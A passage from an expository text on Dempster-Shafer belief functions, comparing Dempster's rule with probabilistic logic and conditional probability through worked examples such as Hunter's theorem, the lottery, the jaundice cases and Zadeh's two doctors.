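Pearl gives a similar example, which he credits to Norman Dalkey, with three exclusive and exhaustive events that each have probability at most 1/2. Each pair of events must then have probability at least 1/2, but each single event can have probability 0, so the pairs would need masses of 1/2 each, or 3/2 in total. Pearl admits that people seldom know such precise bounds, and he adds a more ordinary example in which two events each have probability 1/2 and nobody knows how they are connected. Each of the four combinations (both events, only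 the first, only the second, neither) can have a probability anywhere from 0 to 1/2, so none of them gets any mass. But the two events and their negations must each have belief 1/2, which would take a total mass of 2.

A general argument covers this case and many others. If a sentence has an exact probability, the belief in it and the belief in its negation add up to 1, so every focal element lies entirely inside or entirely outside the sentence. If both A and B have exact probabilities, every focal element must lie inside one of the four combinations of their truth values. Each combination is a single world, so the belief function is a single probability distribution, which the probabilities of A and B determine only when one of them is 0 or 1. Modus ponens is an exception because its premises do not distinguish between the two worlds where A is false, and they fix the total probability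 of each group of worlds that they do distinguish. For a rule with two conditions, these totals are usually not fixed, because the sentences A₁, A₂ and "if A₁ and A₂ then B" divide the worlds into five groups, and their probabilities supply only four equations.

The same argument explains another of Pearl's examples, in which E₁ has probability 1/2 and E₂ is independent of E₁ but has an unknown probability. Whatever that probability is, E₁ and E₂ have the same truth value with probability 1/2. A belief function that matched both probabilities of 1/2 exactly would need all its mass on single worlds, so it could not also give zero belief to both E₂ and its negation.

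Conditional probabilities can also produce lower bounds that no belief function fits. Suppose we know that Igor fights with probability 0.6 if he has more than three drinks and 0.2 if he does not, but have no idea how often he drinks that much. Each of the four combinations of drinking and fighting then has a lower bound of 0. But the four pairs that join a case where he has more than three drinks with a case where he does not have lower bounds of 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. These sum to 1.4, so no belief function fits. In *Approximate Deduction in Single Evidential Bodies*, Ruspini (2013) represented conditional knowledge as intervals of conditional probability and derived formulas for integrating it with estimates of unconditional probabilities.

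Pearl concludes that states of knowledge which belief functions can represent are "rather rare". Grosof gives belief functions "a useful middle position" between single probabilities and arbitrary intervals. Shafer rejects the comparison because he does not regard Bel as a bound on an unknown probability. That answers the charge of inaccuracy, but someone who knows two probabilities and nothing about their connection still needs a way to represent this. Given "A has probability 1/2" and "B has probability 1/2", Dempster's rule would assign probability 1/4 to each combination of truth values for A and B. Like maximum entropy, it treats A and B as independent when their connection is unknown.

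A belief function and a set of distributions that match may no longer match after conditioning. In the murder case with two male suspects, Dempster conditioning gave a belief of 0.7 in Tom's guilt once Phil was cleared. But one of the original distributions assigns 0.7 to Phil and 0.3 to a woman, and conditioning it on Phil's innocence gives Tom probability 0. For this kind of reason, Pearl considers it unsatisfactory to interpret belief functions as sets of distributions when combining evidence. The interpretation is safe for drawing conclusions from a fixed belief function.

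### Entailment with beliefs as premises

One conclusion of that safe kind is that Adams and Levine's bound on uncertainty also holds for belief functions. Suppose that premises A₁, …, Aₙ entail C. Choose a distribution P from the set that gives C its lowest probability, so that P(C) = Bel(C). By their theorem, 1 − P(C) is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties under P. Each P(Aᵢ) is at least Bel(Aᵢ), so replacing probabilities by beliefs can only increase that sum:

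1 − Bel(C) ≤ [1 − Bel(A₁)] + … + [1 − Bel(Aₙ)]

However, "uncertainty" now means 1 − Bel(A), the plausibility of not-A, which counts missing evidence as well as contrary evidence. A premise with no evidence for it has uncertainty 1 and makes the bound useless, even if there is no evidence against it.

Belief functions also allow some premises that are inconsistent under Nilsson's equations. He requires P(A) and P(if A then B) to add up to at least 1, but this requirement doesn't apply to belief functions because a belief of 0.6 in A does not imply a belief of 0.4 in not-A. The table compares three pairs of premises.

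| A | If A then B | Range for P(B) | Range for Bel(B) | Bel(B) by Dempster's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | no solution | 0 to 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column treats the premises as independent pieces of evidence, each assigning its remaining mass to the whole frame, so belief in B is the product of the two premises' beliefs. The plausibility of B is 1 in every row because neither premise is evidence against B. Nilsson's upper limit is 0.8 in the first row because he treats the remaining 0.2 as the probability that the conditional is false.

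Some premises are too contradictory for any belief function to satisfy. For example, none can give 0.9 to both A and not-A, because the two beliefs cannot add up to more than 1. Two separate sources can still supply one of these beliefs each, and Dempster's rule can combine them. The conflict is 0.81, and after rescaling, A and not-A each have belief 0.09 / 0.19 ≈ 0.47. Their uncertainties are now about 0.53 each and add up to more than 1, which satisfies the theorem's bound for contradictory sentences. The sources' original figures do not satisfy it, because their uncertainties add up to only 0.2.

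Yen reports that Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, conjectured that two mass functions are not combinable if no distribution satisfies both. No distribution does so here, so the conjecture would rule out combining these sources. Yen replies that each mass function is conditional on its own source, so the two figures of 0.9 describe different conditional probabilities, which need not agree, and Dempster's rule can be applied unless the conflict is total.

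### Admitting inconsistent assignments

Chen (2013), in *Some Extensions of Probabilistic Logic*, a paper from 1986, made a more radical change. Chen considered consistency an unnatural assumption and gave two examples. One is about Dick, who is both a Quaker and a Republican, where Quakers are pacifists and Republicans are not. The other consists of "Tweety is a bird", "birds can fly" and "Tweety is a penguin". (The second list is consistent as it stands, and contradicts itself only if one adds that penguins are birds that cannot fly.)

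Chen keeps the contradictory branches of Nilsson's tree and uses all 2ⁿ truth assignments for n sentences as the frame of discernment. Each sentence corresponds to the set of assignments in which it is true, and a mass function distributes belief over sets of assignments. To find the interval for a new sentence, Chen adds it to the list, extends the tree to form a larger frame, finds a mass function that fits the intervals already given, and reads the new interval from that function. If every interval is a single point and only consistent assignments remain, the result is Nilsson's logic.

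Including the inconsistent assignments breaks the logical connections between sentences. For A, "if A then B" and B, one of the four extra assignments makes the first two true and the third false. If both premises are certain, all the probability can go to that assignment, so B's probability can be anything from 0 to 1. Maximum entropy over all eight assignments always gives B a probability of 1/2, whatever the premises' probabilities, because nothing links B to them. Chen's procedure needs a further principle for choosing the masses, since its fourth step is only to "find" a mass function. However, *Some Extensions of Probabilistic Logic* proposes in its abstract to revise the numbers repeatedly until they satisfy constraints between the sentences, a technique from computer vision. Such constraints could restore the lost connections.

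McLeish had a narrower purpose in *Probabilistic Logic: Some Comments and Possible Use for Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (1986), which was to model default reasoning. She did this by adding inconsistent vectors, columns of truth values that Nilsson would exclude, to his matrix. In the abstract of her 1987 paper, she objects that Nilsson's entailment does not always yield an acceptable result. She reports that a new scheme, which extends the maximum entropy approach to Dempster-Shafer theory, gives well-defined results even with only consistent worlds. For the default case with inconsistent vectors, she reports "more sensible entailment values" than in her earlier attempt.

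The first result matters more, since it suggests that the inconsistent vectors were not needed to get an answer. This is possible because, as the second row of the table above shows, a belief function over consistent worlds can fit premises that no probability distribution satisfies.

Admitting inconsistent vectors does not by itself settle whether a penguin flies. Suppose that "Tweety is a penguin", "if she is a penguin, she is a bird", "if she is a bird, she flies" and "if she is a penguin, she does not fly" all have probability 1. Nilsson's method then has no solution. Two inconsistent vectors make all four sentences true, one with "Tweety flies" true and the other with it false. If we admit both, the probability that she flies can be anything from 0 to 1, and its maximum-entropy value is 1/2. If we admit only the one where she does not fly, the probability is 0, as people expect, but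 the modeller has supplied that answer by choosing the vector. Nothing in the method gives the rule about penguins priority over the rule about birds.

It is also unclear what a probability on an inconsistent assignment would measure. It cannot be the chance that the assignment describes Tweety, since no bird both flies and does not fly. The assignment may be inconsistent only because the rule "birds fly" was badly translated into logic. A rule with exceptions can be true even if Tweety is a bird that does not fly. On this view, the assignment describes an ordinary world, and the rule should not be written as a plain conditional. McLeish's later work fits this view. *A Model for Non-Monotonic Reasoning Using Dempster's Rule* (Deutsch-McLeish, 2013) divides the frame into four consistent possibilities: flying penguins, non-flying penguins, other flying birds and other non-flying birds.

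The other possibility is that the assignment records what the sources assert. For the two sources with beliefs of 0.9 in A and in not-A, Chen's frame would then list "A" and "not-A" as separate sentences, whose sets overlap in the assignment where both are true. That assignment receives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so Dempster's rule has nothing to discard, and the 0.81 records the disagreement much as mass on the empty set does in Smets's version. However, both A and not-A keep a belief of 0.9, so the listed sentence "not-A" no longer means that A is false. Chen defines the plausibility of a sentence as 1 minus the support for its negation. If the listed "not-A" is used as the negation of A, then A has a belief of 0.9 and a plausibility of 0.1.

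### Tolerating contradictions and withdrawing conclusions

Allowing inconsistent assignments does not by itself make inference non-monotonic. The proof that new premises can only narrow a range does not require consistent assignments, and it also works for sets of mass functions. In the penguin case, the larger frame gives a range from 0 to 1 where Nilsson had no solution. But the range was already 0 to 1 when the only premises were that Tweety is a bird and that birds fly, so there was no conclusion to withdraw. The extension can accommodate the contradiction because it yields weaker conclusions even before the contradiction arises.

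A reasoner can lose a conclusion if it starts with consistent worlds and admits inconsistent assignments only when the premises can't be satisfied without them. "Tweety flies" then has probability 1 until the information about penguins is added, and a range from 0 to 1 afterwards. A reasoner can also lose a conclusion by picking one solution from the range, as maximum entropy does. McLeish's scheme extends maximum entropy, so any non-monotonicity in it could come from the choice of a solution, whether or not it admits inconsistent assignments.

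The rescaling step of Dempster's rule, called normalisation, is another possible source of non-monotonicity in belief functions. Yager (2013), in *Normalization and the Representation of Nonmonotonic Knowledge in the Theory of Evidence*, relates monotonicity to a shrinking gap between belief and plausibility as knowledge accumulates, and shows that normalisation can violate monotonicity. Suppose a jaundiced patient's evidence puts 0.9 on gallstones and 0.1 on "hepatitis or cirrhosis". The interval from belief to plausibility for hepatitis is 0 to 0.1. If a test then rules out gallstones, rescaling raises the 0.1 to 1, and the interval becomes 0 to 1. Without conflict, no rescaling occurs and combining evidence cannot widen the interval.

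If the premises are bodies of evidence and the conclusion is "the plausibility of hepatitis is at most 0.1", this is non-monotonic in the strict sense. Grosof would describe it differently. He treats a belief function as bounds on probabilities conditional on a piece of evidence, so the two intervals concern different quantities, one conditional on the first finding and the other on both, and do not contradict each other. But the axioms of probability alone do not allow us to derive any constraint on the second quantity from bounds that depend on each finding separately. Dempster's rule is an additional assumption that provides this constraint, as Grosof's principle of inheritance does for Triton station wagons.

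### A claimed isomorphism

In *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST Benchmark Problem*, Aragão and Alcântara (2024) claim a closer connection between the theories. They report an isomorphism (a one-to-one translation that preserves structure) between the apparatus of Dempster-Shafer theory and a probabilistic logic, and use it to replace Dempster's rule. Grosof's result rules out an isomorphism between belief functions and *all* sets of probability bounds, but belief functions do correspond one-to-one to some of those sets.

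The translation that Aragão and Alcântara use for combining evidence is not of this kind. It divides each mass equally among the members of its set:

μ(x) = the sum of m(H) / |H| over all sets H that contain x

where |H| is the number of possibilities in H. Smets uses the same division to obtain betting probabilities. Both the vacuous belief function and equal chances for the four diagnoses in the jaundice case become 0.25 for each diagnosis, so one cannot recover the original masses. The translation removes the very difference between ignorance and equal chances that belief functions were meant to express.

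Aragão and Alcântara use a test case from Jean Dezert in which two equally reliable doctors consider three possible diagnoses, A, B and C. Doctor 1 assigns a mass of 0.6 to A and 0.4 to "A or B". Doctor 2 assigns, for example, 0.3 to "A or B", 0.5 to C and 0.2 to the whole frame. The conflict is 0.5, and Dempster's rule gives 0.6 to A and 0.4 to "A or B", the same as doctor 1's masses. Doctor 2 has no influence on the result, however their mass is divided among those three sets, unless all of it is on C. Aragão and Alcântara regard this as a defect in the rule and prove that their method gives a figure different from both doctors' masses.

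That success looks hollow once the numbers are worked through. The translation gives doctor 1 weights of 0.8 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C, and doctor 2 weights of about 0.22, 0.22 and 0.57. Multiplying the weights for each diagnosis and rescaling gives 0.8, 0.2 and 0, which are doctor 1's translated weights again. The figure for A differs from the original 0.6 only because the translation split doctor 1's mass on "A or B". Doctor 2 still has no influence, and arguably should have none here, because doctor 2's evidence does not favour either A or B over the other and doctor 1 has already given C a plausibility of 0.

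## When Dempster's rule and conditional probability agree about combined evidence

Dempster's rule needs only two mass functions to combine two pieces of evidence, but probability theory needs more information. If one finding makes liver disease 0.8 probable and another makes it 0.6 probable, the probability of the disease given both findings also depends on how common the disease is and how often the findings occur together. Hunter proved that the two theories agree under certain assumptions of this kind, and gave examples of how much their answers can differ when an assumption fails.

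### Hunter's theorem

Hunter writes E₁ and E₂ for the two pieces of evidence and, like Yen, treats masses as conditional probabilities. A mass m₁(S) = 0.8 means that S has probability 0.8 given E₁. The theorem has five conditions:

- Both mass functions have the same focal elements, S₁, …, Sₖ, which form a partition: no two of them overlap, and together they cover the frame.
- Before any evidence, these sets are equally probable, so P(Sᵢ) = 1/k.
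- Given any one of the sets, the two pieces of evidence are independent: P(E₁ and E₂ | Sᵢ) = P(E₁ | Sᵢ) × P(E₂ | Sᵢ).
- The masses are the conditional probabilities: m₁(Sᵢ) = P(Sᵢ | E₁) and m₂(Sᵢ) = P(Sᵢ | E₂).
- E₁ and E₂ can occur together: P(E₁ and E₂) > 0.

If all five hold, the combined mass of each Sᵢ equals its probability given both pieces of evidence. For any other proposition A, the combined belief is the lowest probability that A can have given both.

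The proof begins with Bayes' theorem, which calculates the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence from its prior probability (its probability before the evidence) and the probability of the evidence given each hypothesis:

P(Sⱼ | E₁ and E₂) = P(E₁ and E₂ | Sⱼ) P(Sⱼ) / Σᵢ P(E₁ and E₂ | Sᵢ) P(Sᵢ)

The priors are equal, so they cancel. Independence then splits each remaining term into two factors:

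P(Sⱼ | E₁ and E₂) = P(E₁ | Sⱼ) P(E₂ | Sⱼ) / Σᵢ P(E₁ | Sᵢ) P(E₂ | Sᵢ)

Bayes' theorem also gives P(E₁ | Sᵢ) = P(Sᵢ | E₁) P(E₁) / P(Sᵢ), and likewise for E₂. P(E₁), P(E₂) and the equal priors have the same value in every term, so they cancel too:

P(Sⱼ | E₁ and E₂) = m₁(Sⱼ) m₂(Sⱼ) / Σᵢ m₁(Sᵢ) m₂(Sᵢ)

This is Dempster's rule. Different sets in a partition don't overlap, so the rule keeps only the products of masses that the two sources assign to the same set, and these products sum to 1 − K.

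To prove the second part, Hunter writes the probability of A given both pieces of evidence as a sum over the sets Sᵢ. Each set contributes its combined mass times the probability of A within it. That probability is 1 if Sᵢ lies inside A. Otherwise, we can choose a distribution that puts all of the set's probability on a world outside A, so the set contributes nothing. The five conditions allow this because they restrict only the totals for whole sets. The lowest possible probability of A is therefore the total combined mass of the sets inside A, which is its belief.

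For example, suppose 500 of 1,000 jaundiced patients have a liver disease (hepatitis or cirrhosis) and 500 have a blockage (gallstones or pancreatic cancer). The first finding occurs in 200 of the liver patients and 50 of the others, so a patient with it has liver disease with probability 0.8. The second occurs in 300 of the liver patients and 200 of the others, so the probability is 0.6. If the findings are independent within each group, 120 liver patients and 20 others have both, and the probability of liver disease given both is 120/140 ≈ 0.86. Dempster's rule combines 0.8 and 0.6 into 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.08), which is also 0.86. Hepatitis gets a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.86, because neither finding distinguishes it from cirrhosis.

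Hunter stresses that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, Dempster conditioning agrees with ordinary conditioning when all the mass is on single worlds, even if those worlds are not equally probable. But Hunter points out that anyone using Dempster's rule as a shortcut to the probabilistic answer needs sufficient conditions.

### Unequal priors

Suppose that the partition has only two members, H and not-H, but they are not equally probable. Hunter shows that, if the other conditions still hold,

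P(H | E₁ and E₂) = P(H | E₁) P(H | E₂) / [P(H | E₁) P(H | E₂) + O(H) P(not-H | E₁) P(not-H | E₂)]

where O(H) = P(H) / P(not-H) is the prior odds of H. Dempster's rule gives the same formula without O(H), so the two agree when the odds are 1. In Hunter's example, H has a prior of 0.999, and its probability is 0.9 given either piece of evidence alone. Dempster's rule combines the two reports of 0.9 into 0.81 / 0.82 ≈ 0.99. The probability of H given both is 0.81 / (0.81 + 999 × 0.01) = 0.075.

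Hunter calls this result counterintuitive but explains that each piece of evidence counts against H, because it lowers the probability of H from 0.999 to 0.9. This divides the odds by 111, from 999 to 9, and a second independent piece of evidence divides them by 111 again. If two independent medical tests each reduced your chance of being healthy from 0.999 to 0.9, you would not conclude that you were 99 per cent likely to be healthy.

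The 0.9 is a posterior probability, so it already takes the prior into account. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) point out in *Every pooling rule has its world* that multiplying the odds of two posteriors counts the prior twice, which changes the result unless the prior is 1/2. They correct this by dividing the product by the prior odds once. In Hunter's example, this gives odds of 9 × 9 / 999 ≈ 0.081, or a probability of 0.075.

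One can also remove the prior from each report before combining the reports. *Evidential Confirmation as Transformed Probability* (Grosof, 2013) measures a piece of evidence by its likelihood ratio, L = P(E | H) / P(E | not-H), and converts this to a mass of L / (1 + L) on H, with the rest on not-H. This mass is the probability H would have given the evidence if its prior were 1/2. Dempster's rule then multiplies the likelihood ratios, which is correct when the pieces of evidence are independent given H and given not-H. In Hunter's example L is 1/111, so each report should put a mass of 1/112 on H instead of 0.9. The prior of 0.999 becomes a third report, and Dempster's rule combines the three into a mass of 0.075 on H.

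For Grosof, a prior is therefore just another piece of evidence, and "everything and nothing is a 'prior'". A report of 0.5 is neutral because combining it with any other report leaves that report unchanged. Grosof adds that people who avoid stating a prior in such systems implicitly assume 0.5. That is true when all the mass is on H and not-H, but a belief function can also leave mass on the whole frame, which Grosof's translation doesn't cover.

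Xu, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Make evidence theory probabilistic again*, extend the same treatment to any number of hypotheses and independent pieces of evidence. They use an example from Jean Dezert and colleagues, who had argued that Dempster's rule agrees with Bayes' only when the priors are equal. A hypothesis has a prior of 0.2, and three pieces of evidence individually give it posteriors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6. Combining these posteriors by Dempster's rule gives 0.14, but the correct probability is 0.73, partly because the 0.5, which looks neutral, is a large increase from 0.2. Removing the prior from the three posteriors changes them to 0.31, 0.80 and 0.86, and Dempster's rule combines these with the prior of 0.2 to give 0.73. Hunter's theorem therefore requires equal priors only because he uses posteriors as masses.

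### Dependent evidence and overlapping sets

Hunter says little about dropping independence because it is well known that two separate posteriors do not determine the joint one. In the jaundice example, the first finding occurs in 200 liver patients and 50 others. If the findings need not be independent, anywhere from none to all of each group might also have the second finding. The probability of liver disease given both findings could then be anything from 0 to 1, while Dempster's rule still gives 0.86.

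Two reports may also agree because they draw on the same information. Black (2013), in *Is Shafer General Bayes?*, imagines two experimenters who each assess the probability of heads as 0.25. Dempster's rule combines their assessments into 0.1. Black thinks this result may be reasonable if their evidence is independent, but unacceptable in the more common case where their evidence is similar. *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (2015) rejects Dempster's rule altogether, partly because when two sources agree on how biased a coin is, we should not conclude that it is much more biased than they say.

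That objection is right about estimates of a coin's bias, but Dempster's rule is meant for combining evidence, not such estimates. *Evidential Reasoning in a Categorial Perspective* (2013) quotes Joseph Halpern and Ronald Fagin, who wrote in 1990 that combining beliefs makes sense "only if we think of the belief functions as representing evidence". Suppose someone has already tossed a fair coin, and each of two independent clues, on its own, reduces the probability that it landed heads to 0.25. Together they do reduce it to 0.1.

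Shafer's own account of independence concerns the sources. In *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence* (2013), a paper from the 1980s, he imagines that Fred announces that the streets are slippery. Fred is truthful 80 per cent of the time and otherwise careless, so, as with the witness in the murder case, the mass is 0.8 on "slippery" and 0.2 on the whole frame. A thermometer that is 99 per cent likely to be working indicates that the streets are not slippery. If Fred's carefulness is independent of the thermometer's condition, Dempster's rule gives "slippery" a belief of 0.04 and "not slippery" 0.95. If Fred is instead 90 per cent likely to be careless when the thermometer is broken, belief in "slippery" drops to 0.005. Shafer calculates this figure from joint probabilities for Fred and the thermometer, since Dempster's rule does not apply to dependent sources.

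Wilson (2013), in *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule*, finds a difficulty in Dempster's original justification, which first treats the sources as independent and then excludes the combinations that contradict each other. If we already know which combinations are impossible, we know that the sources are not independent. Shafer avoids this with an analogy in which people pick codes at random, independently of each other, and use them to encode true messages. Only when we decode the messages do we discover that some pairs of codes are impossible. Wilson accepts that the two steps make sense in this story, but thinks that it will often be very hard to judge whether real evidence resembles it. (The penguin rules raise this problem, since penguins are birds.)

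Hunter's next example keeps the probabilistic conditions but lets the focal elements overlap. The frame is {a, b, c}, and both mass functions put 0.5 on {a, b} and 0.5 on {b, c}. These two sets share only b, and pairing one with the other accounts for half of the total product, so Dempster's rule gives {b} a mass of 0.5. But Hunter constructs a distribution that satisfies his conditions and gives b a probability of 0.

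Hunter's conditions force b to have probability 0. They require {a, b} and {b, c} each to have probability 0.5 given E₁. These two probabilities sum to 1, as do those of a, b and c, but the first sum counts b twice. The comparison is therefore not quite fair, because a set's mass equals its probability only when no other focal element overlaps it. Here {a, b} has a belief of 0.5 and a plausibility of 1, so its probability could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. If we replace Hunter's exact probabilities with these bounds and allow the two sets to have equal priors above 0.5, b can have a positive probability. It can also have probability 0, though, so his conclusion still holds.

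Fung and Chong (2013), in *Metaprobability and Dempster-Shafer in Evidential Reasoning*, found the same effect with a die. One sensor reports that half of a very long series of throws were odd, and another reports that half of a second series were small (three or less). Dempster's rule combines these reports into a mass of exactly 0.25 on each of {1, 3}, {2}, {4, 6} and {5}. But a die that landed only on 1 or 4 could produce the same two reports, so they do not establish that the probability of 2 is 0.25. Fung and Chong conclude that the reports are not distinct evidence because both series came from the same die, even though the throws were separate.

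### The lottery

Hunter thinks his last example shows a serious defect in Dempster's rule. A lottery has 112 participants and one winner. You know the winning number and can see all but one digit of Jones's ticket, and every digit you can see matches. Hunter represents this evidence by a mass of 0.1 on "Jones wins" and 0.9 on "Jones does not win". You also have evidence that the lottery is fair, which he represents by a mass of 1/112 on each participant. The focal elements of each mass function form a partition, but the two partitions differ.

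Dempster's rule multiplies Jones's 1/112 by 0.1 and every other participant's by 0.9. After rescaling, the belief that Jones wins is 0.1 / (0.1 + 111 × 0.9) = 0.001. The lottery's fairness alone would give him 1/112, or about 0.009. Hunter finds it absurd that seeing a ticket that almost matches the winning number makes Jones less likely to win.

For the probabilistic calculation, Hunter gives all 112 participants equal priors and keeps the independence conditions. The evidence of fairness then leaves everyone's probability at 1/112, so Jones's probability given both pieces of evidence is still 0.1.

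A reviewer objected that both pieces of evidence make it unlikely that Jones will win, so it is no surprise that together they make it even less likely. Hunter replied that a hypothesis can be improbable given some evidence without that evidence counting against it. The ticket raises Jones's probability of winning from 1/112 to 0.1. Hunter also changed the example so that you see the whole ticket and are 90 per cent certain it is the winning ticket. Dempster's rule then gives Jones 0.9 / (0.9 + 111 × 0.1) = 0.075, while the probability that he wins remains 0.9.

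Hunter's reply to the reviewer is correct, but it also casts doubt on his mass function. A mass of 0.9 on "Jones does not win" gives each of the other 111 participants a plausibility of 0.9 and Jones only 0.1. Under Dempster's rule, the ticket therefore favours every other participant over Jones by nine to one, whereas Hunter's whole point is that it is evidence in Jones's favour.

Shafer left the mass that did not support Fred's announcement on the whole frame. We can do the same for the ticket, although Hunter's paper does not. Jones's 1/112 then keeps its full value, because both "Jones wins" and the whole frame are compatible with Jones winning, while every other participant's 1/112 is multiplied by 0.9. After normalization, the result for Jones is 1 / (1 + 111 × 0.9) ≈ 0.0099, slightly above 1/112.

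| Mass on "Jones wins" | Where the rest goes | Belief by Dempster's rule | Hunter's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | "Jones does not win" | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | Whole frame | 0.0099 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | "Jones does not win" | 0.075 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | Whole frame | 0.083 | 0.9 |

Moving the mass to the whole frame stops evidence for Jones from lowering his chances. But 0.083 is still far from 0.9, because the number 0.9 means different things in the two theories. Hunter treats it as a posterior that already includes the prior of 1/112, which in Grosof's terms is the fairness of the lottery. In Dempster's rule, it is the strength of the ticket evidence alone, which must still be combined with the evidence about the lottery.

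To raise Jones's probability from 1/112 to 0.1, the ticket has to multiply his odds by 111/9 ≈ 12.3. As separate evidence, this corresponds to a mass of about 0.92 on "Jones wins" and 0.08 on the whole frame. Dempster's rule combines these masses with the fair lottery to give the same 0.1. For a posterior of 0.9, the mass on "Jones wins" would have to be about 0.999.

Hunter's mass function has some justification, however. His 0.1 presumably comes from the ten possible values of the hidden digit. Jones wins exactly when that digit matches, so 0.9 on "Jones does not win" seems right, but this also means that the hidden digit and the identity of the winner are not independent. *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities* (2013) notes more generally that Dempster's rule does not apply when both pieces of evidence concern a single underlying probability function. So either the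 mass function misrepresents the ticket or the two pieces of evidence are not distinct, and either way the lottery does not show that the rule fails when its own conditions are met. It does show that the usual probabilistic test of independence, which Hunter's example passes, is not enough to determine when the rule can be used.

How we translate reports into masses can also decide which theory seems to perform better. Berlenko and Krinkin (2026), in *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule*, compared the two on maps that robots build by estimating whether each small square of floor is occupied. If a sensor reading makes a square 0.8 likely to be occupied, a mass of 0.6 on "occupied" matches it when we divide the uncommitted 0.4 equally between "occupied" and "empty". A mass of 0.75 matches it when we compare plausibilities, which are 1 for "occupied"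 and 0.25 for "empty". With the first match, the probabilistic method did better on every measure in all 15 simulated comparisons, though by small margins. With the second, Dempster's rule did better in all 15 on two measures, the accuracy of the probabilities and the sharpness of the boundaries.

### When the message is itself evidence

Dempster's rule has more difficulty with a version of the lottery in which, instead of seeing the ticket, you hear a witness announce that Jones won. The witness is truthful with probability 0.9 and otherwise picks one of the 112 names at random. Shafer represents such testimony by putting 0.9 on "Jones wins" and 0.1 on the whole frame, so belief in Jones is again 0.083. The conflict is 0.89, and the answer depends on the small mass that remains, as in Zadeh's example of two doctors who disagree.

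Bayes' theorem gives Jones a probability of 0.90. A careless witness would name Jones only once in 112 times, so the witness naming him is strong evidence that the announcement was truthful. Dempster's rule does not use this evidence. Its result of 0.083 would be correct if a careless witness were certain to name Jones.

Shafer's defence is that we may have no idea what a careless person is likely to say, and so no probabilities to use in Bayes' theorem. In Fred's case, a Bayesian needs a prior for slippery streets and the probability that a careless remark happens to be true, and Shafer thinks the second may be even harder to justify. But he accepts that the Bayesian argument is more convincing when there is good evidence for both numbers. The lottery example has good evidence for both, so by Shafer's standard the answer should be 0.90.

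Laskey (2013), in *Belief in Belief Functions* (written in 1987), shows that the same problem arises in Shafer's story of the random codes. A spy investigates whether the enemy will attack at dawn and sends the message "banana". There is a 2/3 probability that she is using a code in which this means "no attack", and a 1/3 probability that she is using one in which it means "I could not find out". The masses are therefore 2/3 on "no attack" and 1/3 on the whole frame. Laskey then changes the second code so that "banana" can mean either "no attack" or "I could not find out". The masses stay the same, since under this code we still cannot tell whether the enemy will attack.

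The change matters to a Bayesian because a spy who has learned that there will be no attack now sends "banana" whichever code she uses. If she was equally likely beforehand to learn this or to learn nothing, the probability that she learned it is 2/3 in the first case and 3/4 in the second. Laskey thinks the choice between the theories depends on whether belief in "no attack" should be higher in the second case. A Bayesian says it should, since any prior for what the spy saw would make it higher. A defender of belief functions replies that if assigning such a prior makes no sense, we have no reason to accept what would follow from one.

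## Probabilities and masses of exactly 0 and 1

Later evidence can outweigh the testimony of a witness who is 90 per cent reliable. In both theories, however, no evidence can lower a probability or belief of exactly 1, and if the evidence contradicts the certain proposition outright, the result is undefined. The best-known objection to Dempster's rule, Zadeh's example of two doctors who disagree about a patient, depends on this property.

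### Why certainty is permanent

Suppose that P(A) = 1 and you learn B, where P(B) > 0. Since P(not-A) = 0, the probability of "not-A and B" is also 0, so P(A and B) = P(B). Therefore

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B) = 1

Suppose that Bel₁(A) = 1 and that Dempster's rule combines m₁ with m₂. Every focal element of m₁ lies inside A, so its intersection with any focal element of m₂ is either empty or inside A. The rule discards the mass on empty intersections and rescales the rest, so the combined belief in A is 1 whatever m₂ is, unless K = 1.

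For example, suppose a doctor assigns a mass of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, so that "meningitis or tumour" has a belief of 1. An independent scan then assigns 0.999 to concussion and 0.001 to the whole frame. Combining the two leaves only the products with 0.001, and rescaling these restores the original 0.99 and 0.01, which ten more such scans would also leave unchanged.

A probability of 0 is just as permanent, because it gives the negation a probability of 1. In Dempster-Shafer theory, a *plausibility* of 0 is permanent but a belief of 0 is not. In the jaundice case, cirrhosis had a belief of 0 after the first finding and 0.42 after the second. A belief function can therefore represent a lack of evidence for a diagnosis without permanently ruling it out.

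The exception is total conflict, K = 1, which occurs when every focal element of one source is disjoint from every focal element of the other. If A is the union of the first source's focal elements, then Bel₁(A) = 1 and Bel₂(not-A) = 1, so the two sources are certain of contradictory propositions. For example, if one doctor is certain that a patient has meningitis, another is certain that it is concussion, and the patient can have only one of them, Dempster's rule gives 0/0.

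Probability theory has no answer here either. Let E₁ and E₂ be the doctors' findings, with P(meningitis | E₁) = 1 and P(concussion | E₂) = 1. Only a patient with both conditions could have both findings, so P(E₁ and E₂) = 0 and the probability of anything given both is undefined. In Nilsson's logic, P(meningitis) = 1 and P(concussion) = 1 are contradictory premises and have no solution. Some programs return 1/2 when one source gives a claim probability 0 and another 1, but Tammet and colleagues point out that this is a convention that does not follow from the rule.

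### Zadeh's two doctors

Zadeh criticised Dempster's rule in a 1979 memorandum. In his example, a patient must have meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. Doctor 1 assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a tumour, while Doctor 2 assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour.

| | Concussion (0.99) | Tumour (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| **Meningitis (0.99)** | conflict: 0.9801 | conflict: 0.0099 |
| **Tumour (0.01)** | conflict: 0.0099 | tumour: 0.0001 |

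The conflict is 0.9999, and rescaling turns the remaining mass of 0.0001 into 0.0001 / 0.0001 = 1. The rule therefore treats a tumour as certain, although both doctors think it very unlikely.

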